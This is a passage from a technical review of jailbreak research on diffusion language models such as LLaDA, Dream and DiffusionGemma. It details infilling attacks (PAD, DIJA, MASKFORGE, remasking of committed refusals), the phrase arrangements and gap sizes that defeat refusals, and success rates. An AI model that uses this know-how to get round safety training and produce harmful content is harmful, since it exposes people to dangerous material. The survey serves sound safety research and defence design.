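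The experiment may exaggerate how quickly the compliance phrase loses its effect. The phrase introduces steps that have to come after it, and when the phrase is placed at token 96, fewer than 30 tokens remain for them. Some responses may therefore have been too short to contain anything harmful.

The judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, may also have missed some responses that begin with an apology and turn harmful later. In a separate check on LLaDA's responses to the DIJA jailbreak, it rated 8% as unsafe, while a second model judge rated 13% unsafe. Two human evaluators, who counted such mixed responses as unsafe, arrived at 14% and 12%. Mixed responses are probably more common when the phrase appears late, so the true rates at later positions could be somewhat higher.

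### An experiment that pointed to the middle

A year earlier, Xie and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about position. They also inserted fixed phrases into the responses of LLaDA's chat version, and found that the attack was more successful the later the phrase appeared. When the phrase was at the very start, the model tended to begin agreeably, then soon return to a refusal and stop. With a later phrase, it might begin with a refusal but then comply with the harmful request, so that the text fitted the phrase. They concluded that the middle tokens matter more for safety than the initial ones, and built their defence around the middle.

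The designs differ in several ways.

| | Wang and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | StrongREJECT | 100 from AdvBench |
| Phrase at the start | Agrees and announces steps | Agrees |
| Phrase further on | The same phrase | Moves on to the next step of a procedure |
| Positions | Tokens 1, 16, 32, 64 and 96 | Tokens 1, 40, 80, 120 and 160 |
| Judge | Llama-Guard-3-8B, safe or unsafe | GPT-4.1, success if above 3 on a scale of 1 to 5 |
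| Most effective position | The start | The later positions |

The most important difference is that Xie and colleagues used one set of phrases at the first token and another in the middle, so phrase and position changed together. After a general offer of help, the model can still decline in the next sentence. A phrase that moves on to the next step implies that instructions are already under way, so a refusal would be out of place around it. The jump in success between the start and the middle may therefore reflect the type of phrase and have little to do with its position.

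Other experiments on LLaDA support this reading. Jeung and colleagues report that ordinary prefilling, which fixes only the opening, had a success rate of 69.6% on requests from the HarmBench test set. Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) found in *DiffuGuard* that a short agreeable opening raised the attack success rate by 76.9 percentage points. The start of a response is clearly a weak point, even if some agreeable phrases fail there.

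The change of phrase can't be the whole explanation, because Xie and colleagues used a single set of phrases from token 40 onwards and success still rose with position. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, success fell over a similar range. The results might differ because the phrases imply harmful text in different places. A phrase that announces steps is normally followed by harmful text, so moving it later leaves less room for that text. A phrase that moves on to the next step also implies earlier steps, which have more room when the phrase is placed later. Neither team tested this explanation. A test would need both kinds of phrase at every position, with equal room for text on either side.

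The judges may also have contributed. GPT-4.1 rated how useful a response would be for causing harm, so it could have given low scores to short, half-hearted answers that followed an agreeable opening. Xie and colleagues compared a smaller version of this judge with five human labellers on 100 answers and found 92% agreement, with false positives in 12% of harmless cases and false negatives in 14% of harmful ones. Those answers came from Llama-2-7B, an autoregressive model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how accurately the judge rates responses in which a diffusion model mixes refusal and compliance.

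The results of Xie and colleagues are good evidence that text fixed in the middle can override a refusal at the beginning, and the table from Wang and colleagues supports this for LLaDA. The Xie results give little support to the idea that the middle matters more than the start, because the effect was strongest at the start in the only experiment that kept the wording constant. This was true for both models and both phrases.

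### How quickly the early steps lose their influence

Li and colleagues varied the step at which a refusal word appeared while keeping its position constant. They forced the first token of LLaDA's response to be "Sorry" at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of 64, using jailbreak prompts that often succeed against the model. The earlier the word appeared, the more it reduced the attack success rate. An early "Sorry" lowered the rate by about 22.6 percentage points more than one inserted midway.

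Position can't explain this difference. By step 32 the decoder has filled about half of the response, and an apology at the front has to outweigh all of that text. As in the KL measurement, a safe token has the most influence while the row is nearly empty.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on a mix of 100 plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. At one chosen step, they immediately committed "sorry" or "can't" at any open position where it was the top prediction. In the base versions of LLaDA and Dream, doing this very early lowered the attack success rate, but most of the benefit was gone after step 8. In the chat versions, the benefit disappeared at around steps 16 to 32.

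This test probably makes the sensitive period look shorter than it is. The rule acts only if the model is already predicting a refusal word, and the model may have stopped doing that late in a harmful response. A late intervention could therefore fail either because the committed word has little influence or because the rule committed no word. Li and colleagues inserted their word every time, so their experiment is better evidence about timing.

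Yamabe and Sakuma found what looks like the reverse, with later interventions succeeding more often. They assumed an attacker who can change the token sequence during denoising by replacing the model's predicted response with a harmful one at a chosen step. The decoder then masks most of that response again and continues. With 128 tokens and 128 steps, an intervention at step 1 leaves only one token of the harmful response in place. That token alone raised the attack success rate on LLaDA's chat version from 2% to 21% in one test, and to 17.3% on average over three runs. The rate was 44.0% at step 4, 88.7% at step 16 and 96.7% at step 32.

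The number of harmful tokens grows with the step number in this design, so an intervention at step 32 leaves about 32 of them. The rise therefore reflects the amount of harmful text more than its timing. The first token, in an otherwise empty row, added about 15 percentage points, while each token between the 16th and the 32nd added about half a point on average. Some of this slowdown is unavoidable, since the rate can't exceed 100%. The first token's large effect is also consistent with the other experiments, in which a committed word matters most when little else is visible.

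### Refusal signals that fade before the decoder commits them

A diffusion model sometimes fails to refuse even when nobody has fixed any tokens. It can predict a refusal word for several steps without committing it. Suppose "sorry" is the top prediction at position 1, with a probability of 0.45, and "steps" is the top prediction at position 6, with a probability of 0.80. A decoder that commits only its most confident prediction keeps "steps" and masks position 1 again. On the next pass, the network's input includes "steps", and the probability of "sorry" may fall to 0.20. An autoregressive model that picks its most probable token would have written "sorry" immediately, because it has to fill position 1 first.

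Li and colleagues observed this kind of competition in LLaDA. In the first three steps after a jailbreak prompt, refusal words and compliance words were both likely in a deep layer of the network, at different positions. By the output layer, the predictions favoured one or the other. Committing tokens at random instead of by confidence lowered the attack success rate on these prompts from 23.95% to 20.65%. The confidence rule therefore seems to discard some refusals, but most of the successful attacks don't depend on it.

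Wang and colleagues measured how long refusal signals last. To find words that signal refusal, they compared the chat and base versions of each model on harmful prompts and collected the tokens whose probability safety training had raised most over the first eight steps and the first eight positions. They then removed tokens that were also likely in answers to harmless programming tasks.

In their analysis, a response contains a refusal signal if any of these tokens is ever the top prediction at any of the first 16 positions, whether or not the decoder commits it. To measure persistence, they added up the probabilities of all the refusal tokens at a position. The signal counts as active while this sum is above a threshold they set from the harmless tasks (0.00589 for LLaDA and 0.00221 for Dream). Persistence is the longest unbroken run of active steps before the decoder commits a token at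 that position.

| Final response | Refusal signal appeared | Decoder committed a refusal token | Mean persistence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.41 steps |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.28 steps |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2% | 4.86 steps |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.77 steps |

According to Wang and colleagues, unsafe responses usually contain evidence of refusal, but it is too weak or too brief for the decoder to commit to a refusal. They built a decoding defence on this idea. The combined probability of refusal tokens stayed much higher through the early and middle steps in safe responses than in unsafe ones, where it was above zero but less stable.

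The 98% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because LLaDA's refusal tokens include "but", "information" and "provide", which also occur in helpful answers. The programming tasks would rarely have shown that these are ordinary words, so some of the signals in unsafe responses may have been unrelated to refusal. The difference in commitment is also partly built in, because nearly all the safe responses are stock refusals, which have to contain refusal tokens. Persistence is more informative. Refusal signals lasted about three times as long in LLaDA's safe responses as in its unsafe ones, and nearly four times as long in Dream's.

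In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) scored each token in LLaDA's first block by how closely its activations matched a direction associated with harmful content. The scores were low early in denoising, rose in the middle and were highest late. Refusals form while the scores are still low, which suggests that the model bases them mainly on the request rather than on harmful text already in the response.

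Lee and colleagues then followed the tokens that scored above the normal range for harmless text when the decoder committed them. In successful jailbreaks, 80% were still above that range 32 steps later and 72% after 96 steps. In failed jailbreaks the figures were 64% and 60%, so a lasting harm signal doesn't by itself mean an attack will succeed. LLaDA keeps committed tokens, so only the activations at those positions can change as the surrounding text fills in, but a refusal word that the decoder hasn't committed can still be replaced.

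All of these experiments used masked diffusion models, so their results may not apply to DiffusionGemma. Its self-conditioning could let a refusal word continue to influence generation without being committed, and its sampler can still replace a harmful word.

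## Attacks that fix text anywhere in a diffusion model's response

In most of the experiments on where refusals form, researchers wrote a few tokens into the response and let the model fill in the rest. Anyone with that control over the response can use the same method to get harmful text. An infilling attack fixes some text in the middle or at the end of a diffusion model's response, often with some at the start, and leaves the other positions masked.

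### Filling gaps as a feature

Diffusion models can fill gaps without extra training, because they are already trained to predict masked tokens from the visible tokens on both sides. *The Devil Behind the Mask* (Wen, Qu et al., 2025) describes several uses for this. A user can mask an unsatisfactory passage and have the model rewrite only that passage. A program can fix the brackets and field names of a JSON record and have the model fill in the values, which guarantees the format. The same method can extract facts from a document into a prepared template.

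For infilling, the decoder starts from a row with fixed tokens at a set of positions F and masks everywhere else. At each denoising step, the network predicts every open position i from

P(y_i | x, y_F, y_C)

where y_F is the fixed text and y_C is whatever the decoder has committed so far. The decoder never samples the positions in F, so the model cannot refuse there.

Prefilling is the special case in which F is the first k positions. A program can also force a word into the middle of an autoregressive model's response, say at position 50, but the model has already written the first 49 tokens without it. In a diffusion model, the forced word is present from the first step and influences the text both before and after it.

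### Why harmless words can displace a refusal

The fixed text doesn't have to be harmful. It only has to be more common in compliant answers than in refusals. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a refusal once F is in place are

P(refusal | x, F) / P(compliance | x, F) = [P(refusal | x) / P(compliance | x)] · [P(F | refusal, x) / P(F | compliance, x)]

Safety training makes the first factor on the right very large, but the second factor can be tiny. Suppose a model refuses a request 98% of the time, which is odds of 49 to 1, and a certain connecting word is 20 times as common in compliant answers as in refusals. Fixing that word lowers the odds to 2.45 to 1, so the model still refuses 71% of the time. Fixing three such words at different positions divides the original odds by 8,000, if the words are independent, and the refusal rate falls below 1%. Words in a real response are not independent and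 a network only approximates these probabilities, but the calculation shows how fixing several innocuous words can make a model comply when fixing one usually would not.

Yamabe and Sakuma measured something close to the second factor. They placed a single word in the middle of LLaDA's otherwise empty response to one harmful request and added up the probabilities of nine refusal phrases. Agreeable words lowered the total substantially, especially those that imply a continuing explanation. Some nouns unrelated to the request also lowered it. Words for weapons and poisons had no consistent effect, probably because refusals often name what they decline to help with. The formula predicts this pattern, but a test on one request can't show how general it is.

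They call the underlying weakness the priming vulnerability: tokens that appear at an intermediate denoising step can steer a safety-trained model towards a harmful response. They describe these tokens as affirmative, but in the test that raised LLaDA's attack success rate from 2% to 21%, random masking determined which token of a harmful response stayed unmasked. That token could have been a comma or an article, so the result doesn't depend on a well-chosen word.

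With about four random tokens in place, the probability of a refusal phrase fell close to zero across the whole test set, but the attack succeeded on only 44% of requests. A model that doesn't give a stock refusal may still write something harmless or useless. The highest success rates in this experiment should also be discounted somewhat, because the judge scores the researchers' text along with the model's own. When the intervention comes at step 32 of 128, about a quarter of the final response is from the harmful answer the researchers supplied.

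### PAD and connecting words

*Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack called PAD (parallel decoding jailbreak). It fixes a few harmless connecting words, which put the parts of an explanation in order, at spread-out positions in the response, and the model writes everything else. The attacker must be able to write into the response before denoising starts, but doesn't need gradients or any further control.

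The researchers sampled harmful requests from AdvBench and used a Gemini model as the judge. The table compares PAD with a direct request and with an ordinary prefill that fixes only a short agreeable opening.

| Model | Direct request | Agreeable opening | PAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA base | 0% | 34% | 90% |
| LLaDA chat | 6% | 70% | 86% |
| MMaDA base | 58% | 88% | 91% |
| MMaDA-MixCoT | 48% | 52% | 97% |

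The 97% is for MMaDA-MixCoT, a version of MMaDA trained to write out its reasoning. It already complied with nearly half of the direct requests. On LLaDA's chat version, the ordinary prefill reached 70%, so PAD added 16 percentage points. The 0% for LLaDA's base version is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that 86% of answers on StrongREJECT were unsafe.

PAD may work better than prefilling because it fixes words later in the response. Without an attack, the model predicted a refusal at the start and, since refusals are short, end-of-sequence tokens at most of the middle and later positions. An agreeable opening suppressed the refusal at the start but left the later predictions unchanged, so the response typically agreed in its first line, then refused and stopped. When words are fixed further along, a short refusal followed by end-of-sequence tokens no longer fits the text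 around it.

The 86% is the best result from four sets of connecting words that Zhang and colleagues tried on LLaDA's chat version. The other three reached between 18% and 74%. The sets that reached 18% and 74% are nearly synonymous, so the effect depends on the exact tokens as well as on their meaning.

It is less clear how much the spread contributes. In a test that varied the number of insertions, one did about as well as two on LLaDA's chat version (87.1% and 86.1%), and three did worse (77.4%), although the paper's text describes three as best for most models. The paper's placement rule puts a single insertion at the start of the response, so it is a prefill with different wording. On MMaDA's base version, however, a second insertion raised the success rate from 69.0% to 90.8%. If these figures are right, the spread matters for some models, but most of the gain on LLaDA's chat version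 comes from the wording. Wording mattered just as much in Struppek and colleagues' prefilling tests on autoregressive models.

Changing the decoder's settings gave little protection. Shorter blocks lowered PAD's success on the chat and reasoning versions by no more than about five percentage points. Committing eight tokens per step lowered success by up to ten points but also makes ordinary answers worse.

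### DIJA and gaps between fixed text

DIJA, Wen and colleagues' attack, fixes more of the response. A second language model writes short, harmless pieces of text to suit the request, leaving gaps for the details, and the diffusion model fills the gaps. The harmful request stays in the prompt unchanged.

The table shows attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The last column gives the best JailbreakBench result, scored by the same model judge, among the earlier attacks in the comparison. Those attacks were all designed for autoregressive models.

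| Model | HarmBench, keyword judge | HarmBench, model judge | JailbreakBench, keyword judge | JailbreakBench, model judge | Best earlier attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA chat | 96.3% | 55.5% | 95.0% | 81.0% | 80.0% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 95.8% | 56.8% | 94.0% | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| Dream chat | 98.3% | 57.5% | 99.0% | 90.0% | 11.5% |
| MMaDA-MixCoT | 97.5% | 46.8% | 98.0% | 79.0% | 42.0% |

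DIJA raised the rate on Dream from 11.5% to 90.0%, the paper's headline result. Dream had resisted the earlier attacks better than the other models, but that resistance gave almost no protection once an attacker had written parts of the response. On LLaDA's chat version, an attack that disguises the request in the prompt did as well as DIJA. DIJA's lead over earlier attacks was larger on HarmBench, where the best of them reached 43.6% on the same model.

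DIJA also worked on three diffusion models for writing code. On JailbreakBench, these models complied with 12% to 37% of requests when asked plainly and 69% to 76% under the attack.

On HarmBench, the keyword judge and the model judge disagree by about 40 percentage points, so at least 40% of LLaDA's responses contained no refusal phrase but were not harmful according to the model judge. A keyword judge is a particularly poor measure here because the fixed text takes up much of the space where a refusal would appear, and the rest of the response may be off-topic or too vague to be useful. The two benchmarks also use different model judges, so the same model's scores of 55.5% and 81.0% may differ because of the requests, the judges or both.

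Wen and colleagues tested which part of the method matters by removing one component at a time and attacking LLaDA's chat version on HarmBench. The figures are from the model judge.

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Plain request | 17.7% |
| Fixed text without gaps | 14.0% |
| Gaps without fixed text between them | 16.8% |
| Fixed text with gaps, same simple wording for every request | 54.8% |
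| Complete attack | 55.5% |

Fixed text alone and gaps alone had no effect, but combining them tripled the success rate. Tailored wording from the second language model added less than one percentage point. The attack therefore succeeds because of how the fixed text and gaps are arranged, and an attacker needs little skill or computation to carry it out.

### How much room the model has

A diffusion model's network receives the whole row, including the masks, so the length of the response is part of its input. An autoregressive model with an output limit doesn't receive this information unless the prompt includes it. In one example from Wen and colleagues, LLaDA 1.5 refused a request when the row was short. When the row was longer, it acknowledged that the subject was sensitive, then gave potentially harmful content. They suggest that the model adapts its answer to the available length, since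 a refusal fills a short row naturally and a long row suggests a detailed answer.

They then made all the gaps in DIJA the same length and varied that length. Gaps of 10 tokens limited the attack on all four models, because little harmful detail fits into so few words. With gaps of 50 tokens, success often declined again because the models filled the extra space with irrelevant or meaningless text.

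Zhang and colleagues found a related limit for connecting words. In a variant of PAD that kept the insertions at fixed positions near the beginning, the success rate on LLaDA's chat version was 80% for responses of 256 and 512 tokens but 54% for 1,024 tokens. In the failed cases, the model usually wrote some coherent text, then filled the rest of the response with repeated empty phrases. When the spacing between insertions grew with response length, the chat and reasoning versions stayed vulnerable at every length tested. The influence of a fixed word seems to fade with distance, so a few words near the start are less able to control a very long response.

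### The attacks on the same requests

Yamabe and Sakuma ran both attacks and their own on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, with GPT-4o as the judge throughout. This allows a fairer comparison than the original papers do.

| Model | No insertion | One random token | About 16 random tokens | PAD | DIJA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA chat | 2.0% | 17.3% | 88.7% | 67.3% | 92.0% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 1.0% | 14.7% | 87.3% | 61.7% | 89.7% |
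| MMaDA-MixCoT | 79.7% | 90.0% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 97.3% |

On both LLaDA models, DIJA did much better than PAD, which fixes only a few words. Sixteen random tokens from complete harmful answers were slightly less effective than DIJA's harmless text, even though they carried more information about the content. MMaDA-MixCoT complied with four in five requests without any attack, so its high rates under attack are weak evidence about infilling.

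A later attack suggests that higher success rates are possible. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *MASKFORGE* that PAD and DIJA use much the same arrangements for every request and fail on a long tail of requests. Their attack adapts the arrangement of gaps and fixed text to the kind of request and learns from earlier attempts. It succeeded on an average of 79.3% of requests over five models and three benchmarks, against about 67% for DIJA. On AdvBench, whose requests it had not learned from, it succeeded on 88.2%, more than 35 percentage points above the next best attack.

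### Removing a refusal that the model has committed

An early "Sorry" protects a response from LLaDA or Dream partly because the decoder normally doesn't remove a committed token. The attack in *Re-Mask and Redirect* (Singh, 2026) turns committed refusal tokens back into masks and fixes a short agreeable opening in the response. It succeeded on 74% to 82% of HarmBench requests across LLaDA 1.5 and the chat versions of LLaDA and Dream, and on 92% to 98% with a generic opening of eight tokens.

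Singh concludes that safety in these models relies heavily on committed tokens being permanent. They are permanent because of a rule in the decoder, not because of anything the network has learned, so anyone who runs the decoder can change that rule. The figures don't separate the effect of deleting the refusal from the effect of the new opening, which is a powerful attack by itself.

### Insertions that DiffusionGemma can overwrite

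DiffusionGemma can replace its own tokens. If an attacker writes a phrase into the response and then lets it change, the model might remove the phrase and refuse.

Participants in a two-day hackathon tested this in July 2026 with 60 StrongREJECT requests, nearly all of which DiffusionGemma refused when no text was inserted. They placed phrases at the start, in the middle or at the end of the response. They compared keeping the inserted tokens fixed throughout denoising with inserting them only at the first step, after which the model could overwrite them. GPT-4.1 scored each response from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing the harmful content was, so the results are average scores, not attack success rates.

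Fixed insertions worked at the start, middle and end of the response. When the model could overwrite the inserted text, the score dropped sharply if the only insertion was at the start, as one would expect. With insertions in the middle and at the end as well, the score stayed much closer to that for fixed insertions, even though the model could have replaced every inserted token.

The participants suggest that the scattered insertions reinforce one another. The sampler discards low-confidence tokens. A single agreeable phrase surrounded by noise has no support from the nearby text, and the request makes a refusal more likely. When there are several such phrases, each makes the others more plausible. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* notes that the model can use text at the end of a block to work out what to write earlier, so a phrase can be supported by text on either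 side of it.

With the invented odds from above, if a model overwrites the only insertion, its refusal rate returns to 98%. If it overwrites one of three, the other two still divide the odds of a refusal by 400, so the rate is about 11%.

Inserted text can also affect the response after the model has replaced it. At the first step, the network predicts all 256 positions from an input that includes the inserted text, and the tokens that the sampler accepts become part of the next input. Self-conditioning also passes on likely candidates, even at positions where the sampler accepted nothing. In one example, the model replaced the inserted phrase with a refusal within a few steps and then answered the harmful question anyway. To undo the effect of an insertion, the model has to revise the surrounding text as well as the inserted phrase.

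In another example, the participants fixed two contradictory statements in the same response. The model wrote text to suit each one and joined the two halves with a string of repeated words. It seems to match each part of the response to the text around it without making the whole consistent, which would also explain how a refusal and harmful instructions can appear side by side.

The participants checked whether the judge's scores reflected only the text they had inserted. They scored each insertion separately and rewrote any that seemed harmful. Insertions that asked for instructions on a harmless subject had much less effect, so the instructional form alone was not enough. However, insertions that named the harmful subject often worked less well than generic continuations, so being more specific did not always make an insertion more effective.

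This is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because the test covered 60 requests with one run per condition. The participants also describe their explanations as mostly intuitions. A second judge gave different scores but ranked the attacks in the same order, so the finding that the model often leaves text in place when it could overwrite it is more reliable than any particular score. That finding also agrees with the LLaDA experiments in which the earliest tokens had the most influence.

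DiffusionGemma freezes each block before it starts the next, so a phrase inserted in the second block can't influence the first. LLaDA's decoder also works through blocks in order, but its network takes the whole sequence as input from the start, including any text that someone has fixed in later blocks.

### What an attacker has to control

These attacks all require control over the response area, but to different degrees. PAD and DIJA need only a starting row with some positions already filled. Yamabe and Sakuma's test changes the row at a chosen step. *Re-Mask and Redirect* requires access to the intermediate states throughout denoising, which limits its immediate use against closed models. Attacks that work through the prompt alone need no control over the response area, and *A Fragile Guardrail* (2026) reports one that succeeded against Gemini Diffusion, a closed model.

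Anyone who runs an open model controls the row, the decoder and the weights, so infilling, like prefilling, is only one of several ways to get around its refusals.

What companies let their customers do matters more. Wen and colleagues found that the public could not insert masks directly into two closed diffusion models, Seed Diffusion and one from Inception Labs. A provider can remove mask symbols from customers' input and start every response from an empty row. Wen and colleagues expect providers to offer some form of infilling anyway, because editing is one of the advantages of diffusion models. Anthropic likewise offered prefilling for its harmless uses before withdrawing it from newer models.

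A provider could restrict the feature instead. Wen and colleagues kept the total length of the gaps at 50 tokens and varied their number. On HarmBench, DIJA's success rate on LLaDA's chat version was 31.5% with one gap, 55.5% with three and 43.5% with ten. A limit of one gap would therefore help, but 31.5% is still well above the 17.7% for a plain request. The three-gap figure is identical to the attack's main result, which used gaps of varying length, so it may not be a separate measurement.

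Ma and colleagues call their attack black-box because it uses only the model's input and output text, but it still requires an interface that accepts text with gaps. They cite Inception Labs' structured-output feature as evidence that such interfaces exist. A customer defines the fields of a JSON record, and the model fills them in parallel. The customer chooses the field names and the provider places them in the response, so they could serve the same purpose as DIJA's fixed text. Ma and colleagues report results only for publicly available models, and it remains unclear whether this route works on a commercial service.

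Autoregressive models also offer structured output, but a field name can't affect the values before it unless it also appears in the prompt. The provider of a hosted diffusion model would have to treat the customer's format as part of the request and check it for harm. DIJA would be fairly easy to detect this way because it doesn't hide the harmful request.

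## Why jailbreak prompts made for left-to-right models often fail on diffusion models

Infilling attacks need control over the response area, but most customers of a hosted model control only the prompt. Many prompt attacks that work on autoregressive models do poorly on diffusion models, and researchers disagree about why. The protection should last if denoising itself removes unsafe text, but if the prompts just don't suit the architecture, it may last only until someone writes better ones.

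### The stepwise-reduction argument

*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that denoising suppresses unsafe text. In the paper's tests, GCG, a gradient-based prompt search, succeeded on 16% of JailbreakBench requests to LLaDA 1.5. Earlier work had reported about 50% for Llama-3-8B, an autoregressive model. Compliant fragments such as "Sure" sometimes appeared in LLaDA's early denoising steps, but the final response was often a refusal.

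To describe this, they define a distance to safety. Let x_t be the state of the response with t denoising steps still to go, so that x_0 is the finished text, and let S be the set of safe responses. The distance is the probability of being outside that set:

D(x_t) = 1 − P(x_t ∈ S)

They then assume that every step shrinks the distance by some factor α_t, which is at least 0 and less than 1:

D(x_{t−1}) ≤ α_t · D(x_t)

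Suppose an attack disturbs the response when t* steps remain and raises the distance to at most δ. Applying the assumption once for each remaining step gives

D(x_0) ≤ δ · α_1 · α_2 · … · α_{t*}

If the attack raises the distance to 0.8 and every factor is 0.9, the probability that the final response is unsafe is at most 2.7% with 32 steps left and at most 52% with four steps left. An early disturbance would therefore have the most time to fade.

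The bound is strong only when the factors are small. Factors of 0.99 also satisfy the assumption, but they give a limit of 58% after 32 steps. The proof is just repeated multiplication, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether the distance really shrinks.

### What the falling distance measures

He et al. estimated the distance for 100 JailbreakBench requests under GCG. At each denoising step, they drew several samples from the model and measured the share that contained none of 28 listed phrases. This share fell over successive steps on LLaDA 1.5, with similar declines on LLaDA's chat version and Dream.

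Most of the phrases are stock refusals, so the estimate measures how often the model refuses. A harmful answer containing the word "illegal", which is on the list, counts as safe. A soup recipe counts as unsafe at every step, so its estimated distance would stay near 1 however many steps the model took. The shrinkage therefore depends on the request and on what the model learned to do with it, and can't be a general property of denoising.

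The estimated distance can also fall when the model corrects nothing. Suppose a model is certain to refuse, and is equally likely to begin with "I cannot" or "My apologies". Before it commits a token, it predicts "I" or "My" for the first position and "cannot" or "apologies" for the second, each with a probability of 0.5. If samples fill the two positions independently, half of them read "I apologies" or "My cannot", which don't count as refusals, so the estimated distance is 0.5. Once the decoder commits "I", the second position becomes "cannot" and the distance drops to 0.

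There is a more general reason to doubt that the curve shows correction. Imagine finishing each sample from step t with the model's normal random decoding. By the law of total probability, the average chance of a safe ending is the same at every step:

average over x_t of P(x_0 ∈ S | x_t) = P(x_0 ∈ S)

Individual responses would move towards or away from safety, but the average could not change. A decline in the average is therefore most likely due to the provisional predictions becoming more coherent.

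He and colleagues forced LLaDA 1.5 to decode strictly from left to right to make the GCG test fair to an attack designed for autoregressive models. The model's freedom to fill positions in any order therefore can't explain the low success rate. The cause might be the safety training, the two-way attention or a poorer search for the attack string. The 50% figure is also for a different model in a different study, which further weakens the comparison.

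### Whether the model corrects committed tokens

LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5 keep every token they commit, so an early "Sure" that later disappears was a prediction the decoder never committed. If the decoder had committed it, "Sure" would remain in the response, though the model could still refuse in the words that followed.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* because the harmful tokens they inserted stayed in place. At every open position, they divided the total probability of 36 refusal tokens by that of 32 compliance tokens and took the logarithm, then added up the results. A positive sum means the model leans towards refusing. They averaged this sum over 400 HarmBench requests, with 128-token responses generated one token per step.

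The lean towards refusal partly recovered when the harmful tokens were inserted at step 1, but not when they were inserted at step 8. This agrees with Yamabe and Sakuma's results for the same kind of intervention, in which the attack success rate rose steeply with the number of harmful tokens in the row. A model can therefore sometimes counter a little harmful text by writing a refusal around it, but it loses this ability within a few steps.

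In these measurements, denoising also helped the attacker under PAD and DIJA, where the sum began near zero and then moved further towards compliance. Part of any change in the sum comes from fewer positions staying open at each step, but that can't turn a positive sum negative. Denoising seems to strengthen whichever tendency is already stronger, rather than always moving the response towards safety.

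The tendency to refuse is also present before denoising begins. In LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream, with the response still fully masked, the ratio of refusal to compliance tokens was 5 to 11 times higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The refusal therefore starts when the model processes the request, and later denoising steps mostly fill in the wording.

These results fit poorly with a bound under which early disturbances matter least. In the experiments on where refusals form, a compliance phrase fixed before the first step overcame nearly all of LLaDA's refusals. When the decoder cannot remove text, the factors α_t must be very close to 1, so the bound guarantees almost no protection.

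### Prompts built for another architecture

Zhang and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2025. They argued that the attacks fail because they were designed for left-to-right models, and that the failures are not evidence that diffusion models are safe. Many of the attacks try to make the model start its response by agreeing, but the opening has less influence over the rest of the response in a diffusion model.

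Their AdvBench results for LLaDA's chat version fit this account. PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the request over several rounds with the target's replies as feedback, succeeded on none of the requests. GCG succeeded on 2%, and the plain request on 6%. Fixing an agreeable opening in the response had succeeded on 70%, so the model was vulnerable, but the GCG and PAIR prompts did not exploit this weakness.

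The results for MMaDA-MixCoT are harder to explain by a protective effect of denoising. The model complied with 48% of plain requests but only 6% of the versions rewritten by PAIR. Since both went through the same denoising process, something about the rewritten prompts must have made them less effective.

Many attacks also fail without producing a refusal. When He and colleagues used PAIR on Dream with HarmBench requests, 61% of the responses contained none of the listed refusal phrases, but a classifier judged only 2% of all responses harmful, so at least 59% were neither stock refusals nor successful attacks. Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern on MMaDA-MixCoT with ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites the request and places it inside another task. On StrongREJECT, 92.7% of the responses contained no refusal phrase, yet their average harm score was 9.4 out of 100, compared with 30.0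 for plain requests.

If denoising had corrected these responses as He and colleagues describe, most of them should contain a refusal. The models may instead have misunderstood the elaborate prompts or answered a different question. They have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a prompt tuned to a more capable model may be too complicated for them.

*Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (Gan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast. AutoDAN, which automatically searches for readable jailbreak prompts, succeeded on 11.5% of HarmBench requests to LLaDA's chat version, while plain requests succeeded 17.7% of the time. The paper's own attack, which fixes text in the response area, succeeded on 76.0%. It still uses AutoDAN, starting from harmful answers that AutoDAN had obtained from an autoregressive model.

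The evidence favours architectural mismatch over steady correction as the reason these prompts fail, but the mismatch still protects a model whose users control only the prompt. Bach and colleagues say that attacks like GCG must be adapted before they can transfer, because they optimise for next-token decoding. How well an adapted version would work remains an open question.

### Trying to force a phrase into the middle

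Xie and colleagues adapted GCG to LLaDA's chat version and tested it on 100 AdvBench requests with two kinds of target. The attack succeeded in 33% of cases when the target was an agreeable phrase at the first token, but in 2% when it was a phrase at the 30th token that continued a procedure. The optimisation loss for the later target stayed high throughout, so the search made little progress towards it.

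They also asked the model in plain words to place a given phrase at a certain point in its response, and it could not do this reliably. They attribute both failures to LLaDA's tendency to fill in responses almost from left to right. A prompt can influence the opening directly, but it affects the 30th token mostly through the 29 tokens before it, which the model has not yet generated.

This finding limits the practical reach of the attacks in the previous section. Text in the middle of a response can override a refusal, but someone who controls only the prompt has great difficulty putting it there. The finding doesn't show that diffusion models are unusual in this respect, because the experiment included no autoregressive model. Forcing an exact phrase at the 30th token of an autoregressive model's response should also be hard, for the same reason. The two targets also used different phrases,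 so position may not explain the whole difference.

The 33% success rate for openings weakens the case for automatic correction. Zhang and colleagues report 2% for GCG on requests from the same benchmark, so adapting the attack to the architecture may have restored much of its strength. Part of the gap could come from differences in how the two teams defined success.

### A harmful request inside a harmless task

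One prompt attack, ReNeLLM, kept much of its effect on LLaDA. He and colleagues found that it succeeded on 63% of JailbreakBench requests to the chat version, while PAIR succeeded on 18% and AutoDAN-Turbo, a later relative of AutoDAN, on 12%. ReNeLLM rewords the harmful request and makes it part of a larger task that looks harmless. With the rewording alone, success fell to 9%, below the 15% for a plain request, and on LLaDA 1.5 it fell from 64% to 10%, so the harmless framing accounted for nearly all of the attack's success.

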